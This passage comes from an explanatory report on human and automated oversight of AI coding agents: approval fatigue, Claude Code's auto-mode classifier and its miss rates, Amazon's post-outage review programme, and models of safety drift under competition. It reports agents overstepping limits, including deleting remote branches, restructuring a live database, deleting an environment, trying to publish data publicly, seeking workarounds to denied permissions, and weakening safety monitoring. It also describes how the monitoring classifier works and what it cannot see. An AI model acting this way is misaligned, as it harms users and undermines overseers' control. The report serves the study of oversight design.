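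None of these studies directly tests the explanations. An experiment could give the bank's request to several copies of the same organization, each with a reviewer who sees the full request. The reviewer could block the final proposal in some copies and only comment in the others. Half of the reviewers in each group would also have a written rule against targeting customers by income, ethnicity or neighbourhood. Comparing the results would show how much the veto and the rule each contribute. The experiment should also include harmless requests, because a reviewer that blocked every loan proposal would appear effective if tested only on the bank's request.

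Until someone runs that experiment, companies can follow the sound advice of Shen and colleagues and test the organization as a whole instead of relying on tests of its members. Their results also suggest an inexpensive additional check. A single Opus 4.1 agent that read the bank's whole request refused to target poor customers, while a team of agents running the same model went ahead. A company could therefore show each new request in full to one agent outside the team and have a person review any request that this agent declines.

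## Permission prompts in a coding agent

A person who works with a single coding agent may have no team of critics to check it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally dealt with this by asking the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. During 2026 Anthropic replaced most of these prompts with an automated check. Anthropic argued that many users had stopped reading the prompts, and published data to support the change.

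### Asking before every command

Someone who asks Claude Code to fix a bug might have to approve searching a folder, running the tests, installing a package, and then running the tests again. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of such prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue.

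Developers' own accounts suggest that some of them approve requests carelessly. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove this, since nearly all the requests may have been harmless. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about prompts, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the 48% figure is probably too high. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

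Users also found ways around the prompts. They could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, but someone has to configure this for each new thing the agent needs, and turning the prompts off was much easier. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off, and 62% of users had either turned them off at some point or set Claude Code to run shell commands without prompting. Without an automated check, many of these users would realistically have had no check.

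*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files (a few reports involved both). Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a remote server, and another that tried to restructure a live database. Both agents were trying to help but went further than the user intended.

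Anthropic released auto mode, its automated check, as an option on 25 March 2026. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, every interactive session in the terminal or the code editor VS Code now starts in auto mode in recent versions, unless someone has chosen another mode.

### How the check decides

In auto mode, the agent can read files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder unchecked, because version control makes those edits easy to undo. A second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the folder and the launch of further agents.

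The classifier works in two steps. A quick filter answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the case and decides again. The user must have authorized the particular action; being helpful to the task isn't enough. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorize the agent to delete branches on a shared server, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

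The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, just as no message could make Waites's critic look at the sources. But if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier has no way to check whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

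After a block, the agent learns the reason and tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person about each action. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends instead. Users and administrators can also add rules that always block certain actions or always require approval for them.

In a team of agents, the classifier also checks each task that one agent hands to another. Without this check, the second agent's work would look fully authorized, because to that agent, an instruction from the first looks just like a request from the user.

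Anthropic's March figures show the usual tradeoff between blocking harmless actions and missing harmful ones. On 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second step cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, adding the second step raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both steps could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The company wrote at the time that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

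### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

The case for making auto mode the default therefore depends on how carefully people review commands before approving them. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command could not run even if the tester approved it.

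The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of this fall may be a selection effect, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start.

These people would have added little as a second layer. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it caught. People and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, so using both would have raised detection only from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

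The 13.6% may not apply to everyone. The code wasn't the testers' own and they would lose nothing if it disappeared, so a developer with a week of unsaved work might look harder. On the other hand, people who know someone is evaluating them usually take more care.

The study also didn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. A check that blocked everything would have stopped every dangerous command, so the 89% is impressive only if the classifier rarely blocks harmless ones. The March tests suggest that it rarely does, but they used different actions and an earlier version of the classifier.

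People did much better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who approved each action separately blocked 60% of these unrequested actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

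The conditions explain much of the difference. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount. The session took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the requests were out of bounds, so participants had a reason to stay alert. Some may also have turned down the lounge pass because they didn't want one. Even so, the result suggests a person can be a useful check when the requests are few and readable.

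Cutting the number of prompts wasn't enough by itself. Another group in Yan's experiment first wrote standing rules, which reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11. These participants approved 67% of the out-of-bounds requests they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each request separately. The comparison isn't quite fair, because anyone who had banned a whole category never saw those requests. In a third group, a model handled eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven that were out of bounds. Participants still approved 46% of the out-of-bounds requests.

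### Flagged sessions and extra pull requests

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using data from customers who had agreed to share it. A model graded how much harm each session caused and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

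This comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts only flagged sessions. Suppose equal numbers of people used each mode and each mode had 63 seriously harmful sessions. If the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also raise a flag, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% despite identical harm. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of sessions behind either percentage.

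Users also chose their own mode, and some chose manual approval because the work was dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most things but checks every action by hand on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual approval is the safer method. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every level of severity, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

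Among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests, or proposed code changes. This productivity figure has the same problem, because the most active developers may have been the first to switch. Someone also has to review the extra changes, and many software teams already say review is their main bottleneck.

Attackers hired to fool the check still got about 7% of their synthetic attacks past it after Anthropic had strengthened it.

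All of these data come from Anthropic, which was measuring its own product at a time when AI companies compete to offer agents that run longer unattended. The data are still good evidence that auto mode is safer than approving prompts out of habit, and it is almost certainly an improvement for the quarter of sessions that had no prompts at all. They don't show that auto mode is safer than a careful reviewer, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it is. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

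### How oversight wears down the overseer

Anthropic treats approval fatigue as a reason to ask people for approval less often. Mitchell and colleagues see it as one part of a larger problem, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the better an automated system works, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails.

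They describe several ways this happens. People who approve a long series of good suggestions develop automation bias, a tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong. They lose track of what the agent is doing and why. Over months, they may also lose the skill to judge the work, because the agent now does the tasks they used to practise on.

Users' fatigue could also make the agents worse. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this feedback loop is possible but don't claim to have observed it.

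The testers' results fit the short-term part of this argument, since detection fell within a single session, but they don't show whether skills fade over months. On that point, the paper relies largely on research about other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent acts. One way users of Claude Code adapted was to switch off the permission prompts.

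The paper calls its remedy "cognitive scaffolding", meaning software and working rules that support an overseer's attention and judgement. One part is strategic friction, which makes people think for themselves before or while the agent works. Before an important approval, for example, the software might prompt the person to state what assumption the approval rests on. Other parts change how reviews are organized. The software could let the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together, so that the person can judge them in relation to each other. The organization could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, and assign approvals to someone who doesn't benefit from saying yes, whereas the person answering Claude Code's prompts was usually the one who wanted the job finished.

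Strategic friction slows each approval, so it is practical for a company only if there are few approvals. If answering a question about assumptions takes 30 seconds, doing it for 100 commands takes 50 minutes, while doing it for five takes two and a half minutes. In practice, strategic friction therefore needs something like auto mode to handle routine requests, which makes the two proposals more compatible than they sound.

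They do conflict over what happens to the person in between. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions when auto mode is the default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests waiting in the morning. The engineer wasn't tired of clicking, but had seen none of the seven hours of work behind them. This is close to the situation Bainbridge warned about.

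### When reviewers are full

Reid and colleagues describe the same decline in whole organizations as "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than their reviewers can follow. Nothing looks wrong because the reviewers keep approving, and the organization may have lost its oversight long before the first serious error gets through. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate that even non-technical employees at the company would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

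Their main remedy is to treat reviewers' attention as limited. The organization sets a maximum number of reviews per person for each level of risk. It tracks how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often they say no, and how many planted errors they catch. When the load passes the limit, the system has to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. This makes agents wait for people, which is the reverse of auto mode.

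Anthropic's figures show why limiting the number of prompts might help. Suppose a person stops 17% of dangerous commands during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. A guard that asks about all 100 commands in a session stops 11% of the dangerous ones on average. A guard that asks only about the ten riskiest, and includes the dangerous command 90% of the time, stops about 15%. Turan reaches the same conclusion with a model of a reviewer who tires, in which asking about more actions makes the outcome less safe beyond some point. But 15% is still very poor, because limiting prompts keeps reviewers from getting worse without improving the 17% rate they start with.

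Reid and colleagues would also keep some decisions for people, even where an agent could make them, so that reviewers stay in practice. They suggest comparing what reviewers catch under their normal load with what someone with enough time catches in the same cases. A large gap would suggest that reviewers are overloaded, while a small one would suggest that nobody could judge the prompts, even with enough time.

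### Why people read plans

Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual commands but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Many of the same people probably review both, so tiredness or indifference can't fully explain why they reject so few commands.

Users can judge a plan more easily than a single command because a plan describes the work in ordinary language and in terms of their goal, which they understand better than the agent does. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of edits carry the most information of any approval request, while single-line raw commands, the most common kind, carry the least. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` lets the agent run whatever that file contains, though the command looks routine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information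 needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Whether it is safe to delete a folder depends on what is in it and whether a copy exists.

A user who rejects or changes a plan avoids hours of work in the wrong direction, whereas a user who reads the fortieth command carefully nearly always finds that it was fine. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) put most of their effort into planning with the agent beforehand and reviewing its work afterwards, and rarely watched it work. Several explained that a design is easier to change than finished code. A task may also need only one plan but dozens of commands, so approving plans is less likely to become a habit.

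However, the two rejection rates measure different things. Many people who reject a plan probably just want a different approach, so their rejections are little evidence that they would notice a dangerous step. Plans may also contain more faults than commands. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its study but no dangerous plans, so nobody knows whether its testers would have caught more than 13.6% of dangerous plans.

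Some evidence suggests that even people who think about an agent's proposals mostly follow them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study a data set with a coding agent and recommend a policy. On four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, and 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices.

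Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake here. But it means that a person who thinks carefully before approving a plan may still not be an independent check. Mitchell and colleagues propose, among other measures, asking for the person's own approach before showing the agent's. This might help more with plans than with commands, because nobody has an independent opinion about the fortieth command.

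### Where to put the pause

For routine work, the best time to pause for human review seems to be before the agent starts, when the person can still easily change the goal and the approach. Automatic plan approval in teams of Claude Code copies removes that review at the point when people seem most willing to object.

Approving the plan doesn't remove the need to check actions, because a plan covers what the agent intends to do if all goes well. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, a step no plan would have listed. Auto mode blocked the upload and asked the user what to do next. Such a check has to run on every action, and software is much better suited to that than a person.

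An agent should also stop for human approval before the few actions that nobody can undo or that affect other people. Some customers Vorwerck describes already require approval for actions that affect others. The engineer at Nuro goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and a manager at Garner Health, a health-care technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, but they had no obvious reason to make up limits on how they use it.

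These prompts should describe consequences, as Yan's did. A tired person is more likely to notice a problem in "Delete 4,000 customer records, with no backup" than in a line of code. The prompts also have to stay rare, and a company can test whether they are rare enough by planting errors and checking whether people catch them.

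## Amazon's added code reviews after its 2026 outages

In March 2026, the same month Anthropic released auto mode, which reduced approvals, Amazon added more of them. After its online shop broke down several times in a week, the company began a 90-day programme of extra checks on the software its customers depend on most. Most public information about the programme comes from internal documents that reporters saw, and Amazon disputes parts of the reporters' account.

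### A week of outages

On 2 March, Amazon's online store showed customers wrong delivery times at checkout. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, which draws on several outlets' reports, says this led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March, a far worse outage kept customers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts for nearly six hours, and Amazon reportedly lost another 6.3 million orders. The company blamed a faulty "software code deployment", the release of a change to a live program.

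Outsiders saw only a small part of the disruption. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that a little over 22,000 people complained to the outage tracker Downdetector, or about one for every 290 orders that Amazon reportedly lost.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the technology behind Amazon's online store, made the outages the main subject of the next weekly operations meeting, on 10 March. The Financial Times broke the story that day in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, having seen Treadwell's email and a briefing note. Amazon replied that the meeting was part of normal business. Large companies do review outages routinely, but Treadwell asked staff to attend the meeting, which is normally optional, and told them that the site's availability had "not been good recently".

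### Controlled friction

Treadwell wrote that Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" into changes to the most critical parts of the shop. CNBC obtained the note, and *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes from CNBC's report. The programme covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, such as ordering and payments, whose failure directly affects customers. For 90 days, engineers reportedly had to meet three requirements to change one of these systems.

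- Additional approvals. Someone beyond the usual reviewer had to agree before the change went live.
- Documentation. Engineers had to record the change in an internal tool, in more detail than before.
- Automated checks. The change had to pass reliability tests that follow Amazon's central engineering rules.

The Decoder points out that Amazon had always had ordinary code reviews, so an additional approval presumably meant a second reviewer. The other two requirements seem to rely on tools and rules Amazon already had. If so, the programme mainly made compulsory what careful teams were already doing.

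A fourth measure is disputed. The Financial Times reported that the briefing note also required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on any AI-assisted change, which would have been a new kind of rule at Amazon. Ars Technica republished the story as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

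Both sides could be partly right. If the additional approvals depended on which system an engineer was changing, they applied to everyone who changed the payment system, with or without AI, and Amazon could truthfully deny adding any specifically for AI users. This doesn't explain why the Financial Times found the sign-off rule in the note, but the rule may have been a proposal that Amazon dropped or narrowed. The denial deserves some weight because thousands of Amazon engineers would know if it were untrue.

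Tying the checks to systems also seems the better design. A mistake in the payment system does great harm whether a person or an AI wrote it. A rule about AI assistance also requires someone to decide what counts as assistance, and an engineer who asks an AI tool a question and then types the change by hand might not think to declare the AI's help.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had already added a check after a much smaller incident. In December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a system that customers use to calculate their costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, the Financial Times reported. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said its new safeguards included mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The company says it received no customer inquiries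 about the interruption and added the safeguards because it wants to learn from its operations.

### The dispute about AI's role

The early version of Treadwell's note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning failures that spread widely. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a contributing factor, along with new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document and found that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. They may have done so to hide something embarrassing or to correct a claim that didn't hold up.

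In a reply published on 11 March, Amazon wrote that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that let one team's error spread too far. It also pointed out that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, sees the reply as defensive because Amazon had published another correction of the same newspaper, about Kiro, three weeks earlier.

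The two accounts contradict each other less than they appear to, because they cover different subjects and periods. A change can be AI-assisted without containing any AI-written code, as in the wiki incident. Amazon's statement is about outages within a single week, whereas the deleted passage described a pattern going back to the third quarter of the previous year. Even if Amazon's reply is entirely accurate, it doesn't explain most of that period.

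The incident that Amazon itself described is hard to call "unrelated to AI". The wiki was out of date, an AI tool turned it into wrong advice, an engineer acted on the advice, and nothing limited the damage. In the Swiss cheese model, these are four holes that lined up, and plugging any of them might have prevented the outage. Amazon has good reason to care most about limiting the damage, since that also protects against errors that don't involve AI, but the AI tool's wrong advice is still relevant.

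It is harder to tell whether AI tools have made outages more common at Amazon. The company told *The Register* that it had seen no compelling evidence of this, and stood by the statement in March. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company provided no data that would let anyone else check. Checking would require knowing how many changes engineers made with and without AI, and how many of each kind led to an incident. Suppose the week's outages were the four high-severity incidents that the Financial Times counted. One AI-related incident among the four would be fewer than expected if engineers used AI for half of all changes, but more than expected if they used it for a tenth. Either way, four incidents are too few to support a conclusion.

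Job cuts may also have contributed to the outages. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units had to handle more urgent incidents each day as a result, which Amazon disputes. The cuts may also have compounded any problems caused by the AI tools, if fewer people had to check more code. In *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026), an Amazon developer identified as Dina describes a job that now consists mostly of fixing what AI breaks. That is one person's experience, but it fits the wider complaint that the work has moved from writing code to checking it.

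The public record shows that bad advice from an AI tool contributed to at least one outage, but not whether AI caused the pattern of incidents.

### After the 90 days

If the programme began around the time of the meeting, it ended in early June. Amazon had presented the extra checks as temporary, to give it time to strengthen its longer-term safeguards. There is no known account of how the programme ended, whether those safeguards were ready in time, which measures Amazon kept, which it automated, or whether outages became rarer and releases slower.

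In a June 2026 interview with *The Register*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, described approval fatigue (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). He compared people who repeatedly approve agents' actions to emergency-room staff who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. He said Amazon would keep human approval for cases that absolutely need it.

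Brandwine prefers to limit what agents can do. The Next Web, a technology news site, describes three layers of limits: fixed rules that prohibit destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions generated for each task. Each agent also has its own identity in the logs, and whoever deployed it remains responsible for what it does. Brandwine says that when an agent fixates on a destructive step, such as deleting a database to upgrade it, telling the agent that it lacks permission makes it look for another way to do the same thing, and that explaining that the step would disrupt live systems works much better.

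Brandwine's interview was not about the retail programme, but the two are compatible. Requiring a second approval on 335 critical systems for three months is roughly the sparing use of human judgement that Brandwine recommends, provided that each system changes rarely enough for the approvers to stay alert. If some systems change fifty times a day, the approvers will probably tire like the nurses Brandwine described.

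Amazon still wanted speed after the outages. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) presents an October memo that urges engineers to bring AI into their daily work as soon as possible. The memo concedes that some teams have measured progress by how much AI people use or how many code changes they make. It calls these measures deeply flawed because they are disconnected from what matters, but expects them to track useful results for some time. Such measures put friction at a disadvantage, because an extra approval lowers the week's number of code changes, while any outage it prevents is not counted. The revised guidelines for engineers emphasize results for customers instead, which should give some credit for keeping the store online.

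*Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported in November that an AWS team called Velocity Labs had taken an open-source AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. A new model that nobody depends on yet can fail without stopping anyone's order, so releasing it quickly is consistent with changing the payment system slowly.

American customers again reported trouble with Amazon's website and app on Black Friday, 27 November, according to International Business Times' *Amazon Down On Black Friday?* (2026). Amazon had not confirmed an outage when the report appeared, and nothing links the complaints to the spring programme or its end.

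### What Amazon paid for

The case is good evidence that a company under strong pressure to move quickly will sometimes choose to add friction. Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had justified job cuts by saying the company needed to be lean and "move fast". It still slowed changes to its most valuable systems within days of losing millions of orders.

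A rough calculation suggests why this was an easy decision, though all its inputs are invented except the 335 systems and the 6.3 million lost orders. If each system changes 20 times a week and the extra checks take half an hour of staff time per change, at $150 an hour, they cost about $6.5 million over 90 days. If Amazon earns a dollar on each order, the outage of 5 March cost it about $6.3 million, so the programme would roughly pay for itself by preventing one such outage. The calculation leaves out the cost of delayed improvements and the customers who ordered again the next day. But it shows that friction can be affordable when a company limits it to the places where failures are expensive.

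Amazon also bore these losses itself and could count them within hours. The peer review at AWS is a partial exception, since by Amazon's own account that incident did little harm. A company may have much less reason to add checks when its agents' mistakes harm other people or are discovered only years later.

Even good outage figures might not have shown whether the friction worked. Amazon started the programme right after an unusually bad week, so the following weeks would probably have been better anyway. If severe outages normally happen at random, once every 90 days on average, there is a 37% chance of having none in a given 90 days. Extra checks may also reduce outages merely by reducing the number of changes, which Amazon could have done without reviewing anything.

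Amazon could learn more from its own records by comparing the 335 systems with slightly less critical ones that had no extra checks. It would need to compare incidents per change, before and during the programme, and how long changes waited. It could also count how often the additional approver objected to something the first reviewer had let through, because if that almost never happened, the second approval mostly just delayed changes.

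An extra approver might not have stopped the incident with the wiki. If the approver had looked up the procedure on the same outdated page, the engineer's change would have appeared correct. Amazon says it has since updated its internal guidance, which removes an error that could have misled the engineer, the AI tool and the approver.

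## Whether competition removes friction

Amazon's outages gave it an obvious reason to add checks. It is less clear whether companies will keep their checks through a year with no outages, while a rival without them releases new features every week. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that everyday pressure gradually reduces safety margins inside an organization, and a mathematical model of AI development shows how rivals can push one another into taking risks.

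### Drift towards the edge

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as having three boundaries, beyond which the company goes broke, the staff have more work than they can bear, or the work becomes unsafe. Within these boundaries people have a lot of freedom, and they keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. Managers reward the cheaper variations and workers prefer the easier ones, which pushes work away from bankruptcy and overload and towards the safety boundary.

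Many people can contribute to the drift without knowing it. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, trucks carried excess loads, the ship took too many passengers, and managers moved it to a port with a different berth and put the crew under time pressure. Each decision made sense locally, but nobody could see how much of the ship's safety margin the others had used up.

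Organizations are especially likely to drop redundant checks, because skipping one usually has no visible effect. Suppose one bad change a month reaches a company's three independent reviewers, who each miss 20% of errors. A bad change gets past all three about once in ten years. If the company drops one reviewer, this happens about once in two years, but there is still a 61% chance that the first year passes without an incident. A manager could easily conclude that the third reviewer was unnecessary and start to wonder whether the second is needed. Agents can weaken checks too. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened safety monitoring while pursuing routine tasks.

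The evidence for this theory comes mostly from accident investigations, which leave out the organizations that faced the same pressure and kept their margins. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later reproduced the drift in a computer simulation. This shows the mechanism is coherent, but not how common it is.

One of Rasmussen's examples also suggests that the drift doesn't require competition. Rasmussen includes Chernobyl among the accidents that grew out of cost pressure in a competitive environment, but a Soviet state power station had no competitors. A company with a monopoly may therefore let its checks weaken too.

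Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help much by themselves, because people adapt to them. Safety campaigns counter the drift, but only while they continue. He thought it more promising to show people where the boundary is and let them learn to work near it. Planting errors can show reviewers that boundary, since a falling detection rate gives a warning before anything has gone wrong.

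### A race in which everyone cuts safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

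Suppose that the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

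*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if the result is above 1. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), two teams each choose a safety of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If two teams are only half as hostile, they take no risk at all. Information makes things worse in many cases: when two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster goes from 50% to 67%.

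In the version without information, all the teams cut safety by the same amount, so no team's chances improve. With two teams, each still wins half the time, as it would if both had chosen full safety. But a team that raised its safety alone would win less often. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest agreements that let all the teams raise safety together, along with joint projects and other ways to reduce enmity.

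The model fits the companies that develop AI better than most companies that use agents. It assumes a single race for one enormous prize, whereas a web shop competes for customers every month and can lose them through an outage. It also assumes that cutting safety always makes a team faster, although a check that catches a fault early can save time on repairs. The most useful lesson for ordinary companies is that racing creates little danger when μ is high, meaning that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The danger therefore depends largely on how much speed a company gains by dropping a check.

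### A worthwhile check that a company drops

Suppose that a check on a company's agents costs $0.5 million a year and prevents $1 million of expected harm, so it is worth having overall. The company bears only 30% of the harm, through refunds and repairs, while its customers and other people bear the rest. The company would be spending $0.5 million to save itself $0.3 million, so it would drop the check even if it had no competitors.

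Competition adds the profit that the company loses when customers leave for faster rivals. The company's net gain from keeping the check is

(its share of the harm × $1 million) − $0.5 million − profit lost to faster rivals

| Share of harm the company bears | No customers lost | $0.2 million of profit lost | $0.4 million of profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$0.2 million | −$0.4 million | −$0.6 million |
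| 60% | +$0.1 million | −$0.1 million | −$0.3 million |
| 100% | +$0.5 million | +$0.3 million | +$0.1 million |

A company that bears 60% of the harm keeps the check if its customers stay, but drops it once it loses more than $0.1 million of profit to faster rivals. Above $0.5 million, it drops the check even if it bears all the harm. Rivals gain much of that lost profit, so that part isn't a loss to society. Competition can therefore lead a company to drop a check that is just as useful as before.

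### Twice the output at one company

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The researchers attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI, although the tools were not assigned at random. They can't say how much of the rest also came from AI.

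The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, and reviewers couldn't keep up. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the company also began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

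A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The number with a human comment grew by about two-thirds, so people were reviewing more pull requests than before but a smaller share of the total.

This looks a lot like Rasmussen's drift. The target created pressure for output, and approving without comment was the easiest way to cope with the load. The company measured progress by the number of merged pull requests, which goes up whether or not anyone has read the code. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output.

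The obvious quality problems did not appear. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that the company didn't need all the human review it used to have. But developers don't undo a change because of a fault nobody has noticed, and the researchers had no data on outages or on how hard the new code will be to maintain. In Rasmussen's account, one would also expect a quiet period while redundant defences decay.

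This is only one company, and its conditions were unusually favourable for AI because developers had no limit on what they could spend on the tools. Other companies have gone further. Murphy-Hill cites the software company StrongDM, which instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

### More code, few extra releases

Dropping review to go faster makes commercial sense only if the extra speed brings in money. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that it does. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Together, the tools raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by as much as 180%, but developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

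The gap is a little smaller than this, because the 180% includes commits by agents that work unattended, and the researchers had no measure of how those agents affect releases. Excluding those agents, commits rose 140% and releases rose 30%.

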